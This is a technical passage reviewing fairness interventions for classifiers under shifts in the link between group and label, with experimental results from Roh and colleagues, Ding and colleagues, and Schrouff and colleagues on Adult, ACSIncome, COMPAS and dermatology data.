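Here π is the share of group 1, and d̄₁ and d̄₀ are the average distances in the two groups. The covariance is zero when the averages are equal. Zafar and colleagues propose either maximizing accuracy while keeping the covariance below a limit, or minimizing the covariance while keeping accuracy above a minimum. Roh and colleagues instead minimize the prediction loss plus λ times a penalty for unfairness. A larger λ increases fairness but reduces accuracy.

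The penalty depends on the link between group and label. Suppose that, in both groups, the average distance is 1 for people with a positive label and −1 for people with a negative label. In the training population of the running example, the group averages are then 0.2 and −0.6, a difference of 0.8. With the deployment base rates, they are 0 and −0.4, a difference of 0.4, so the penalty for the same classifier is half as large.

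Covariance is convenient because it is a convex function of a linear model's coefficients, so training won't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But it only roughly approximates demographic parity. If half of group 1 is at a signed distance of 1 from the decision boundary and the other half at −1, while a fifth of group 0 is at 4 and the rest at −1, both groups have an average distance of zero. The covariance is therefore zero, even though 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 receive positive predictions.

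### Adversarial Debiasing: a second model that predicts the group

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains two models together: a predictor, which estimates the label from the features, and an adversary, which estimates the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary succeeds, the output contains information about group membership, and training changes the predictor to remove that information.

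What the adversary receives determines the fairness criterion:

- For demographic parity, it receives only the predictor's output.
- For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so it gains nothing from group differences that the label already explains.
- For equal opportunity, it receives the output and trains only on people with a positive label.

At each step, the adversary's weights move in the direction that reduces its own loss, L_A. The predictor's weights W move against the direction

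∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where L_P is the prediction loss and all gradients are with respect to W. The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of that improvement that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that better predictions don't help the adversary. The third actively raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

When the groups are equal in size, an adversary that can only guess the group has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Given the output of a perfect classifier in the running example, it can reduce its loss to 0.607 with the training base rates but only to 0.672 with the deployment base rates. As with the covariance penalty, the stronger correlation between group and label in the training data penalizes the predictor more than the deployment population warrants.

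Zhang and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently powerful adversary can predict the group no better than by guessing, the predictor's output is independent of the group. Independence is a stronger condition than equal average scores, and it is harder to reach because their convergence proof needs assumptions that most neural networks don't satisfy. In their test on the Adult dataset, the method brought the groups' error rates to within about 1% of equalized odds.

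Their toy example shows how a model trained this way can depend on the correlation in its training data. The inputs are a person's group, r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement, u, whose average is one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression learns a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. With an adversary enforcing parity, the score becomes 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r exactly cancels the group difference in u, which dropping r from the inputs would not do. But if that difference later shrank from 1 to 0.5, the weight would stay the same, and members of group 1 would on average score 0.3 lower than members of group 0.

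### FairBatch: changing the batch shares

Most models learn from small random batches of records. If one cell supplies more of each batch, its errors influence the model more. FairBatch adjusts each cell's share during training without changing the model or its loss function.

For equal opportunity, the method has a single dial, λ, the share of each batch that consists of positive cases from group 0. The positive cases from group 1 make up the rest of the positive share, and the share of negative cases stays fixed. After each epoch, or pass through the data, FairBatch compares the error rates on positive cases in the two groups. It raises λ by a small step α if group 0 has the higher error rate, and lowers it by α if group 1 does. (One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the formula is correct.)

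In the running example's training data, λ starts at 0.10 and the share of group 1's positive cases starts at 0.30. With α = 0.005 and batches of 200, each batch initially contains about 20 positive cases from group 0 and 60 from group 1. If the model misses more cases in group 0, each batch in the next epoch contains about 21 and 59.

Reweighing sets its weights before training, without measuring the resulting model's fairness, whereas FairBatch keeps adjusting λ during training as long as a gap remains. Roh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distance between λ and its best value after t updates of step size α is at most the larger of α and the starting distance minus tα. If the best value is 0.1 away, steps of 0.005 take 20 epochs to reach it, and λ then stays within 0.005 of it. A smaller step is more precise but slower. They chose α by cross-validation from the range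 0.0001 to 0.05, aiming for high accuracy and low unfairness. The proof assumes that the model trains fully after every change of λ, but in practice it trains for only one epoch.

Equalized odds needs two adjustable parameters, one for positive and one for negative cases, and each update changes only the one for the cases with the larger gap between groups. The proof doesn't cover this version. For demographic parity, FairBatch shifts the balance between positive and negative cases within each group. If all four cells are equal in size and the model errs equally often on a group's positive and negative cases, it predicts positive for exactly half of that group. Parity follows when this holds for both groups. With unequal cells, the condition is more complicated because a group's rate of positive predictions then depends on its base rate.

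### Why the data come first

A fairness constraint compares the groups on whatever data it receives. Suppose a model has a parity gap of g on its training data (group 1's positive rate minus group 0's). Under the stable features assumption, and with the same group sizes and overall label rate, the formula for the positive rate gives its gap in deployment as

g + (c_deploy − c_train) × Δ̄.

Here c_train is the base-rate gap in the training data, adjusted or not, and Δ̄ is the average of TPR − FPR over two groups of equal size. If the constraint works perfectly, g is zero, and the remaining disparity in deployment is proportional to the difference between the training and deployment values of c.

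The medical test from the earlier example, which is positive for 75% of ill people and 25% of healthy people, shows all three possibilities. Each row of the table gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity on its own training data, applied to the deployment population, where c is 0.2:

| Data used for training | c in those data | Positive rate, group 1 | Positive rate, group 0 | Error rate |
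|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 32% | 40% | 29.5% |
| Adjusted to deployment | 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 27.5% |
| Reweighed | 0 | 50% | 40% | 25% |

Reweighing overcorrects the data. In the reweighed data, the test is positive equally often in both groups, so a model that follows the test already satisfies parity and the constraint has no effect. When that model is applied to a population where group and label are still correlated, group 1 receives more positive predictions. Training on the original data leaves the opposite gap, as described earlier.

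The reweighed classifier also has the lowest error rate and satisfies equalized odds, so a team aiming for equalized odds would prefer it. The overcorrection is a problem only for criteria that depend on base rates, such as demographic parity.

A team could in principle leave the data alone and loosen the constraint. In the medical example, a classifier with a parity gap of 0.09 on the original training data has no gap in deployment. But the team would need to know the deployment link to find that number, and cross-validating on the old data would lead it to choose a stricter setting. Roh and colleagues saw signs of this when they plotted accuracy against unfairness for FairBatch trained on unadjusted data. They call the resulting curve "inversed", as one would expect if tightening the constraint past a certain point made the model both less accurate and less fair in the new population. Adjusting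 the data first corrects the measurements used for tuning as well as for training.

The order also matters because resampling the data after training does not change the model, and retraining the model without the constraint could undo the fairness that the constraint achieved.

When FairBatch enforces equalized odds and the overall label rate hasn't changed, it should reach about the same model with or without the adjustment. FairBatch sets the share of each group within each label itself, overriding the shares that the resampling produced, and the error rate for each combination of group and label doesn't depend on how many examples it has. This expectation agrees with the result of Maity and colleagues that equalized odds alone can handle a changed correlation between group and label when the label rate is stable. Roh and colleagues tested demographic parity alone and together with equalized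 odds, but not equalized odds alone under a shift.

### Tests with a link half as strong

The main experiments in the 2023 paper use logistic regression and average results over five random seeds. The training data are a synthetic dataset of 2,000 records with two features, COMPAS with 5,278 records, and Adult with 43,131. Gender is the sensitive attribute in both real datasets. Roh and colleagues resampled the test data within each label-group cell so that c was half its training value, and gave their method the exact new value. They compared their method with the in-processing methods alone and with reweighing followed by the same in-processing methods.

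They measure unfairness as the largest difference between a group's positive rate and the overall positive rate. For groups of equal size, this is half the parity gap used elsewhere in this discussion, so a disparity of 0.048 means a gap of about 10 percentage points. The table shows the disparity of models trained for demographic parity alone:

| Dataset and method | Constraint alone | Reweighing, then constraint | Deployment link, then constraint |
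|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Fairness Constraints | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Synthetic, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Synthetic, FairBatch | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, Fairness Constraints | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, FairBatch | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| Adult, Fairness Constraints | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
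| Adult, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Adult, FairBatch | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

Without any constraint, the disparities were 0.173, 0.129 and 0.074 on the three datasets. Adjusting the training data to match the link between the sensitive attribute and the label at deployment, then applying a fairness constraint, gave lower disparity than the constraint alone in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, Adversarial Debiasing on Adult, disparity was the same, but accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.3%.

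The clearest result is for FairBatch on the synthetic data, where adjusting the data raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6% and reduced the disparity almost to zero (0.003). A FairBatch model trained directly on the deployment distribution had the same disparity and an accuracy of 83.8%, so the adjustment reversed nearly all of the loss caused by the shift. It reversed less of the loss on COMPAS, where the disparity was 0.027 with adjusted data and 0.012 for the model trained on the deployment distribution.

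The COMPAS gains are also uncertain. Without the adjustment, FairBatch's disparity there was 0.038 ± 0.013. The adjustment reduced the disparity of Fairness Constraints from 0.050 ± 0.021 to 0.037 ± 0.021. If the margins are standard deviations over the five seeds, the improvement is about one standard error for Fairness Constraints and about two for FairBatch. The differences for FairBatch on the other two datasets are much larger than the noise.

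Reweighing before the constraint made the disparity worse than the constraint alone in eight of the nine comparisons. The test's design largely explains this, because when the deployment value of c is half the training value, leaving the data unadjusted and removing the link completely miss the target by the same amount in opposite directions. For FairBatch on the synthetic data, where c was 0.36 in training and 0.18 in deployment, the formula in the previous subsection predicts disparities of about 0.06 in both cases, assuming evenly split groups and labels. The observed values were 0.048 and 0.055. As in the medical example, the reweighed model was more accurate, at 85.9%, because its constraint had less to correct.

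If the link had nearly vanished in deployment, reweighing would have aimed close to the right target. These results therefore show that adjusting to a wrong target can be harmful, but not whether reweighing is better or worse than an unadjusted constraint for shifts of other sizes.

Developers often have to meet more than one fairness criterion, so Roh and colleagues repeated the tests with demographic parity and equalized odds combined. They scored each model by the worse of its two disparities. Adjusting the training data to match the deployment correlation again lowered this score in eight of nine comparisons. For FairBatch, it fell from 0.091 to 0.058 on the synthetic data, from 0.187 to 0.130 on COMPAS and from 0.049 to 0.037 on Adult. An informative classifier can't satisfy both criteria exactly while the groups' base rates differ, so none of these scores could have reached zero.

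The exception was Adversarial Debiasing on COMPAS, whose disparity rose from 0.111 to 0.117, but the margins of about ±0.04 are many times larger than this difference. A more worrying result is that on Adult, Fairness Constraints without the adjustment had a disparity of 0.078, slightly higher than the 0.074 of logistic regression with no fairness constraint. With adjusted data, Fairness Constraints had a disparity of 0.033. Reweighing was also less harmful with two criteria, and improved on the constraint alone in four of the nine comparisons.

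The methods reached similar accuracy in these tests partly because of how they were tuned. Roh and colleagues tuned each method by cross-validation on its own training data, adjusted or not, and chose the fairest settings whose accuracy was in line with the other methods. This makes the differences in fairness easier to compare, but the results give little information about how accurate each method could have been.

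They also tried the optional step from the previous section, which spreads the weights unevenly within cells to keep the new data close to the old. It offers no clear benefit for fairness. On the synthetic data, it raised FairBatch's disparity from 0.003 to 0.010 and lowered the disparities of the other two methods by less than 0.01.

### Weaker, stronger and misjudged links

In further tests on the synthetic data, Roh and colleagues varied the deployment value of c from 10% to 150% of the training value. At 10%, FairBatch alone had a disparity of 0.108, and the adjustment reduced it to 0.003. They suspected that the constraint was reducing a different bias from the one in the test data. The formula predicts a disparity of about 0.10 for a shift of that size, which supports their explanation.

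When the link was stronger in deployment than in training, FairBatch alone could not reach high fairness at any setting. Strengthening the link in the training data made this possible but reduced accuracy. Some loss is unavoidable because, by Zhao and Gordon's bound, a classifier that satisfies parity for two groups of equal size has an error rate of at least c/2. Accuracy can't exceed 82% when c is 0.36, or 73% when c is 150% of that value. A team facing a stronger link has to decide whether parity is worth the lost accuracy, or whether a criterion that doesn't depend on base rates would suit the application better.

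These tests gave the method the correct deployment value. In the earlier tests with a wrong target, where the true value was 60% of the training value, the adjustment made predictions fairer only when the specified value was above 30%. The formula helps explain this cut-off. Unadjusted data is 40 percentage points from the true value, so a wrong target improves fairness only if it is off by less than about 40 points. The break-even point should be slightly above 20%, because a model trained against a weaker link is less constrained and has a larger Δ̄. On COMPAS, the cut-off was also 30%, and accuracy at every target was similar to or better than with the constraint alone.

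Giving the method a range instead of a single value is safer. With a range of ±10% around the true value, the results were close to those with the exact value. The gains were smaller with ±50% and disappeared with ±100%, where performance matched that of the constraint alone. As described earlier, a wider range leads to a smaller correction. A team that is very unsure about the link between the sensitive attribute and the label at deployment therefore risks little by using a range wide enough to reflect its uncertainty.

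Two small experiments tested the adjustment on corrupted training data. When Roh and colleagues randomly flipped the recorded group of 10% of people, the disparity was 0.069 with the adjustment and 0.087 without it, and the adjustment lowered accuracy by one percentage point. With 30% flipped, the disparity was 0.101 with the adjustment and 0.165 without it, and accuracy fell by about four points. In the other experiment, an attack changed 10% of the training labels in one group to reduce accuracy as much as possible. The adjustment raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.1% at about the same disparity, still well below the 77.3% that FairBatch achieved on clean data. Roh and colleagues call both results preliminary, and neither justifies using the method as a defence against bad data.

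### What resampled test data leave out

Resampling within label-group cells changes the size of each cell but not the distribution of features within it. The stable features assumption therefore holds by construction, and the tests can't show what happens when the features change along with the link between group and label. If a new scanner raised the FPR in one group, as in the earlier example, a model could satisfy parity on perfectly adjusted data and still violate it in deployment.

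One test in the paper goes slightly further. In the synthetic data, a person's group depends on their two features, through a rule that involves rotating them by a fixed angle. Roh and colleagues changed the angle to halve c, which left the features and labels as they were but reassigned some people to the other group. This does alter the distribution of features within each cell, so it breaks the assumption. The gains survived:

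| Method | Constraint alone | Reweighing, then constraint | Deployment link, then constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Constraints | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| FairBatch | 0.051 | 0.036 | 0.015 |

FairBatch's remaining disparity was five times as large as in the resampled test, possibly because of the change within cells. With demographic parity and equalized odds combined, reweighing left disparities of 0.053 for Fairness Constraints and 0.054 for Adversarial Debiasing, about the same as the 0.052 and 0.057 left by matching the deployment link.

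This is encouraging, but the violation was mild, the dataset had two features, and the overall distribution of those features didn't change. Real populations can differ in many features at once. The paper tests such a case only once, by training a model on income data from the 1990s and deploying it on data from the 2010s.

### Other evidence on combining interventions

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments, and later studies rarely combine adjusted data with a fairness constraint. Angelozzi and Arcolezi's 2026 benchmark, for example, tests pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing one at a time. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a more refined kind of reweighting, which estimates how each training record affects the model's loss in each group, then reduces the weights of records that favour one group at the other's expense. This roughly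 halved the unfairness of an ordinary model on average across seven datasets. But they compared it only with other pre-processing methods, and did not add a constraint or change the base rates.

Research on this combination is lacking, even though its component methods are well known. In a sample of GitHub projects, *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that resampling was the most common form of pre-processing and fairness constraints the most common form of in-processing, each appearing in 20.7% of projects. The reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 29 projects, so they are a rough guide at best.

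The broadest study of combined interventions predates Roh's paper and doesn't involve a shift. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine interventions and 50 combinations of them with logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset. They averaged the results over three random splits and evaluated nine fairness measures. A single intervention beat two on fairness in 44% of comparisons, so adding a second one usually helped, but not reliably. Three did no better than two on fairness and gave worse accuracy or F1 scores in 75% of comparisons. (The F1 score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.)

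Compatibility mattered more than the number of interventions. The combination that appeared most often among the ten best and the one that appeared most often among the ten worst each used three methods and differed only in the post-processing method. Ghai and colleagues left every method at its default settings, which may have contributed to this difference, because a constraint tuned for the original data can be too strong or too weak for transformed data. For the first stage, they used the disparate impact remover and optimized pre-processing but not reweighing, so their results provide little evidence about reweighing.

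Some of the improvement in fairness came with worse predictions for one or both groups. As the number of interventions rose from zero to three, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% in the privileged group and from 63% to 49% in the unprivileged group. On the Adult dataset, 13 interventions or combinations narrowed the difference in false negative rates between men and women, but 10 of them raised the rate for at least one group.

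Smaller studies also give mixed results. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), pre-processing was enough on COMPAS, where the model was already quite fair. On Adult, further interventions made a neural network fairer but also made explanations of its predictions less reliable. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combines in-processing with post-processing instead. It trains a model under a constraint until unfairness falls below a set level and then adjusts the predictions. The results generally fell between those of the two methods alone.

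In all of these combinations, each step is meant to reduce the same unfairness, so a later step may have little left to correct or may undo part of an earlier one. Roh's first step instead only matches the data to the deployment population. That is a good reason to expect it to work better with a constraint than a second debiasing method would, but so far the direct evidence comes from the researchers who designed it.

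## Whether the gains survive real changes in population

In a new decade or a new hospital, both people's features and the link between group and label can change, and resampled test data can't reproduce this combined change. Only one test in the 2023 paper by Roh and colleagues uses a change of this kind. Most other studies of real populations measured how fairness changed but didn't adjust the training data to preserve it.

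### Training on the 1990s, testing on the 2010s

Roh and colleagues trained models on Adult, which comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and tested them on ACSIncome, which comes from a different Census Bureau survey in the 2010s. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced ACSIncome as a replacement for Adult. Both datasets label whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Roh and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute and demographic parity as the fairness criterion. They estimated the new base-rate gap c from a sample of 1,000 of the roughly 1.4 million ACSIncome records and got 0.140, compared with a true value of 0.147.

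| Method | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Constraints alone | 64.6% ± 1.3 | 0.104 ± 0.015 |
| Fairness Constraints, adjusted data | 66.5% ± 1.0 | 0.079 ± 0.011 |
| Adversarial Debiasing alone | 63.7% ± 3.1 | 0.137 ± 0.037 |
| Adversarial Debiasing, adjusted data | 63.8% ± 2.3 | 0.051 ± 0.048 |
| FairBatch alone | 64.3% ± 0.7 | 0.128 ± 0.021 |
| FairBatch, adjusted data | 69.4% ± 0.2 | 0.068 ± 0.006 |
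| FairBatch trained on the 2010s data | 70.4% ± 0.7 | 0.044 ± 0.035 |

Disparity means the same thing as in the earlier tests, so it is about half the parity gap when the groups are similar in size.

Adjusting the data lowered the disparity for all three methods. FairBatch improved most clearly. Without the adjustment, it was 6.1 percentage points less accurate than the same method trained on the 2010s data, and its disparity was 0.084 higher. Adjustment recovered five-sixths of the lost accuracy and about 70% of the lost fairness. Adversarial Debiasing's accuracy hardly changed, and its fairness result is much less certain, because a disparity of 0.051 with a margin of 0.048 suggests that some runs came close to parity while others had a disparity of about 0.1.

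All of these models had low accuracy for this dataset. On the 2018 version of ACSIncome, Ding and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.1% for a rule that always predicts the more common label, an income of $50,000 or less. FairBatch without the adjustment was barely more accurate than this rule and far less fair, since the rule satisfies demographic parity perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression trained on ACSIncome reached 77.1%. The shift can't explain all of the difference, because even the FairBatch model trained on the new data reached only 70.4%. The fairness constraint also lowers accuracy somewhat, and a model that has to work on both Adult (14 attributes) and ACSIncome (ten) can use only the features they share.

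### Did the adjustment change anything?

The paper doesn't give the value of c in Adult, but it is easy to estimate. According to Ding and colleagues, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, and at the 89th percentile among women. So about 24% of people and 11% of women had a positive label. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the men's base rate was about 30% and c was about 0.195.

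According to the preprint's appendix, Roh and colleagues gave their optimization the 90% interval around the estimate of 0.140, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 records, the margin is ±0.121 if the groups are equal in size and wider if they aren't, so the interval runs at least from 0.019 to 0.261. Adult's c of 0.195 is well inside it. If only half of the people in Adult were men, c would be 0.26, which is still inside. Roh and colleagues used 43,131 of the 48,842 records, but leaving out the rest would have had to raise c by a third to put it above the interval.

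When c is already inside the interval, neither the optimization nor its semidefinite relaxation changes anything. Every person gets a weight of 1, and the "adjusted" dataset is a random resample of the original. In that case, under the procedure as printed, the models trained with and without the adjustment should have performed about equally well. Instead, with the adjustment, FairBatch's accuracy rose by five percentage points and its disparity fell by almost half.

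The experiment may have used the estimate itself as the target, which would explain the result. In the main text, the method is run "with this estimation", which could mean either the estimate or the interval. A narrower interval would not have been enough to produce the result, because with the normal approximation it would run from about 0.09 to 0.19 and the optimization would stop almost immediately. The slip in the preprint's pseudocode doesn't explain the result either, because the reported estimate is close to the true value, so it must come from the correct formula.

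Tuning is another possible explanation. Roh and colleagues tuned each method on its own training data, and two nearly identical datasets can lead to different settings. A difference in settings that hardly affects results on Adult could change them a great deal on data from 20 years later. Rerunning the experiment and recording c in the adjusted data would show which explanation is right.

If the target was 0.140, the adjustment lowered c in the training data by about 0.055. Under the stable features assumption, this changes the parity gap in deployment by 0.055 × (TPR − FPR), which is at most 0.055, so the disparity changes by less than 0.03. The fall of 0.025 for Fairness Constraints is within that limit, but the falls of 0.060 for FairBatch and 0.086 for Adversarial Debiasing are two to three times the limit. Something other than a better match to the deployment link must have contributed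 to those two gains.

### What else changed between the two surveys

The same reasoning applies to the models' initial unfairness. The link between sex and income weakened from about 0.195 to 0.147. If a classifier satisfied parity on Adult and separates high from low earners about equally well in both groups, a change of 0.05 should open a parity gap of less than 0.05, which corresponds to a disparity of less than 0.025. Without the adjustment, however, the three methods had disparities of 0.104 to 0.137.

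In the earlier test on artificially shifted Adult data, c fell by half, or about 0.10, twice as much as in the real change. Yet FairBatch alone had a much larger disparity on the real data, at 0.128 compared with 0.017 in the artificial test.

The meaning of a positive label also changed, because the threshold stayed at $50,000 while consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018. A positive label marked roughly the top quarter of earners in 1994 and the top 37% in the 2018 data. Men went from two-thirds of the dataset to about half. Adult comes from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month, while ACSIncome comes from the American Community Survey, which is mandatory and goes to about 3.5 million households a year.

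A method that adjusts only c can't correct most of this shift. The overall rate of 37% and the gap of 0.147 imply new base rates of about 0.44 for men and 0.29 for women, up from 0.30 and 0.11. Both rates rose a lot, but the gap between them narrowed only a little. Weights based on all four cells would count each high-earning woman in Adult about four times and each low-earning man about 0.6 times, but the optimization would leave everyone's weight at or near 1.

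Roh and colleagues also compared the features of the two datasets using principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few combinations that capture most of the variation. They found that the distributions differed and concluded that their method works even when the features shift. But this comparison pools everyone, so it doesn't show whether the features changed within each combination of label and group. The pooled distribution would differ even under the stable features assumption, because high-earning women had become more common. The large disparity of the unadjusted models is better evidence that the assumption failed.

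The choice of income threshold affects both the share of positive labels and the accuracy lost in achieving parity. Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the original survey records with exact incomes, then varied the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. This fits the theory that parity requires a greater loss of accuracy when the base-rate gap is larger, since the gap must be small when the threshold is so high that almost nobody in either group reaches it. As wages rise, a fixed threshold gets closer to the middle of the income distribution. The trade-off between parity and accuracy for a model trained on Adult is therefore different in later data, even if the relative incomes of men and women stay the same.

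### The comparisons the test leaves out

The results table has no row for logistic regression without a fairness constraint, so it can't show whether the constraints learned on the 1990s data made the predictions for the 2010s any fairer. An unconstrained model might also have had a disparity of 0.13.

There is no row for ordinary reweighing either. Reweighing aims for a c of zero, which is 0.147 away from the new value, while the c of the unadjusted data is only about 0.05 away, so reweighing should do worse than the constraint alone. But this prediction could easily be wrong, since most of the disparity seems to have other causes.

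An even more useful third comparison would be a model trained on data resampled to contain 37% positive labels, with c unchanged. If it did as well as the adjusted models, the gains would have little to do with the link between sex and income.

The test covers one sensitive attribute, one country and one pair of datasets, between which the link weakened. It doesn't cover a link that grows stronger, which was the harder case in the synthetic experiments, and it doesn't include equalized odds. The five random seeds measure variation between training runs, not between populations, so even a gain many times larger than its margin is evidence from only one change in population.

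### Across states and years

Ding and colleagues provide the data for a much broader test. Besides income, they define prediction tasks for public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. For each task, they supply 255 datasets, one for every US state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. They use these to measure how fairness changes across places and over time.

The comparison across states used gradient boosted decision trees trained to predict income in one state and tested in the 49 others. It measured demographic parity by race, both before and after each group's decision threshold was adjusted so that the model satisfied parity in its training state. When a model was applied to another state, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, and a model that satisfied parity in its training state often violated it elsewhere. Results were similar for the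 other four tasks and when equal opportunity was the criterion.

A difference in base rates between states would be enough to produce this. Suppose a classifier with a TPR − FPR of 0.5 satisfies parity in a state where c is 0.15. In a state where c is 0.05, it would have a parity gap of about 0.05 in the opposite direction. Ding and colleagues don't separate the changes in fairness due to base rates from those due to features, so their results don't show how often adjusting for c would have helped.

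Even when models were trained and tested in the same state, the same intervention had different effects in different states. Learned fair representations, a pre-processing method, reduced the parity gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Threshold adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by almost 5% in others. The size of an effect in one population is therefore a weak guide to its size in another.

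Time made much less difference. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed essentially constant, so a classifier that satisfied parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018. The gap was stable both for a model without a constraint and for models with pre-processing, in-processing or threshold adjustment.

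This stability over time is compatible with the poor transfer from Adult to ACSIncome. The national comparison covers four years of one survey, with the same questions and little time for base rates to change, while the comparison between Adult and ACSIncome covers more than 20 years and a change of survey. Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was more stable over time than across states. The simplest explanation is that the national population changed less over four years than populations differ between states. Base rates for each state and year would show whether that is true.

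Another comparison used models trained from scratch in each period. The 1994 model had a true positive rate of 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for Black people, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. A model trained on 32 times as much data from 2018 had rates of 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. So retraining on recent data alone doesn't make a model fair. The fixed $50,000 income threshold complicates the comparison, because that income was much more ordinary in 2018.

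Where the population is a mixture, a team also has to choose the level at which to intervene:

| Method | Accuracy, one national model | Parity gap | Accuracy, one model per state | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

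These gaps are measured across the whole country. Separate models for each state were more accurate and about as fair or fairer. The national model with adjusted thresholds satisfies parity for the United States as a whole, but not necessarily in any particular state. Dependence shift has the same limitation. If a hospital chain estimates c from all its sites together, the adjusted data may not match any one site.

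Ding and colleagues tested each intervention separately, so they never combined pre-processing with an in-processing constraint. Their only pre-processing method was learned fair representations, which also did badly in the benchmarks described earlier. Their findings show that fairness can change from place to place, but they don't show whether Roh's procedure would prevent these changes.

That experiment would take little effort with these datasets. In a single year, there are 2,550 ways to choose one state or Puerto Rico for training and another for testing. For each pair, a team could draw 1,000 labelled records from the test state, estimate c, and train the same constrained model on unadjusted, reweighed and adjusted data. The link would be stronger in the test state for some pairs and weaker for others. The results would show how often the adjustment helps, and whether it helps more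 when c differs more between the two states.

### Testing which parts of a population have changed

Adjusting for c is the right remedy only if the link between group and label has changed. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed statistical tests to identify what has changed. They begin with a causal diagram. In their dermatology example, age and sex influence which skin condition a patient has, and all three influence how the photographs look. They then test which of these variables the move to a new population has affected directly.

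The diagram leads to sufficient conditions for a measure to stay the same in the new population:

| Measure | Stays the same if this is unchanged |
|---|---|
| Error rate | The probability of each label, given the model's inputs |
| Demographic parity gap | The distribution of inputs within each group |
| Equalized-odds gap | The distribution of inputs, given label and group |

The last condition is the stable features assumption. A dependence shift usually breaks the other two.

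Simple comparisons between populations can mislead, because a change in one variable also changes the variables it influences. Suppose a skin condition affects 10% of patients under 50 and 30% of older patients in each of two countries. If half of the patients are older in one country and 60% in the other, the overall rates are 20% and 22%. The condition seems more common in the second country, although the rate within each age group is the same in both.

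Schrouff and colleagues remove such effects with weights. To test one variable, they:

1. Split the data from each population into two parts, one for calculating weights and one for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to predict which population a patient comes from, using only the variables that influence the one under test.
3. Weight the patients in the second part by the inverse of these probabilities, so that the influencing variables have the same distribution in both populations.
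4. Compare the weighted averages of the variable under test, and repeat the comparison on many random resamples.

An image has too many dimensions for this, so they first replace it with the output of a model trained on the original population.

In tests where the correct answer was known, the method compared random halves of one dataset and reported a difference about 5% of the time, as it should, though this rate was less predictable with small samples. When some of the younger patients with a particular condition were removed, the method correctly identified the affected age groups and conditions.

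The tests compare averages, so they can miss a change that leaves the average unchanged. They may miss even a large change if the sample is small, and will detect changes too small to affect fairness if it is very large. They also don't measure how much each change contributed to the unfairness.

The deployment sample in Roh's procedure is enough to test whether group sizes and base rates have changed, but not whether the features have. A team that records features for the same people can test the stable features assumption too. It can also run a candidate model on this data and measure demographic parity directly, which doesn't require labels. With 500 people in each group, a parity gap of about 0.25, which FairBatch had on ACSIncome, would be easy to detect.

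### A skin classifier in a new country

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to a neural network that recognises 26 common skin conditions, with a further category for everything else. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right condition is among the model's three highest-ranked predictions. Across ten training runs, the largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data.

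Everything they tested had changed:

- **Group sizes.** The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. The share of each sex was about the same.
- **Labels within groups.** After balancing age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in prevalence. Among women over 65, for instance, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US data, while actinic keratosis and seborrheic dermatitis were more common in Colombia.
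- **Images within labels and groups.** The images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. Older women with one type of growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US data and five in Colombia.

Schrouff and colleagues describe this as a compound shift. None of the conditions in the table above held, so there was no reason to expect any of the fairness measures to stay the same.

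The change in labels is a form of dependence shift, and it could have produced a large age gap by itself. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy conditions and 60% of the time on hard ones, for patients of every age. If 80% of cases in every age group are easy, its accuracy is 84% at every age. If only 40% of older patients in a new country have easy conditions, its accuracy for them falls to 72%, which creates a 12-point age gap. The model is still equally accurate at every age for patients with the same condition, so reweighting the test data by condition would close the gap.

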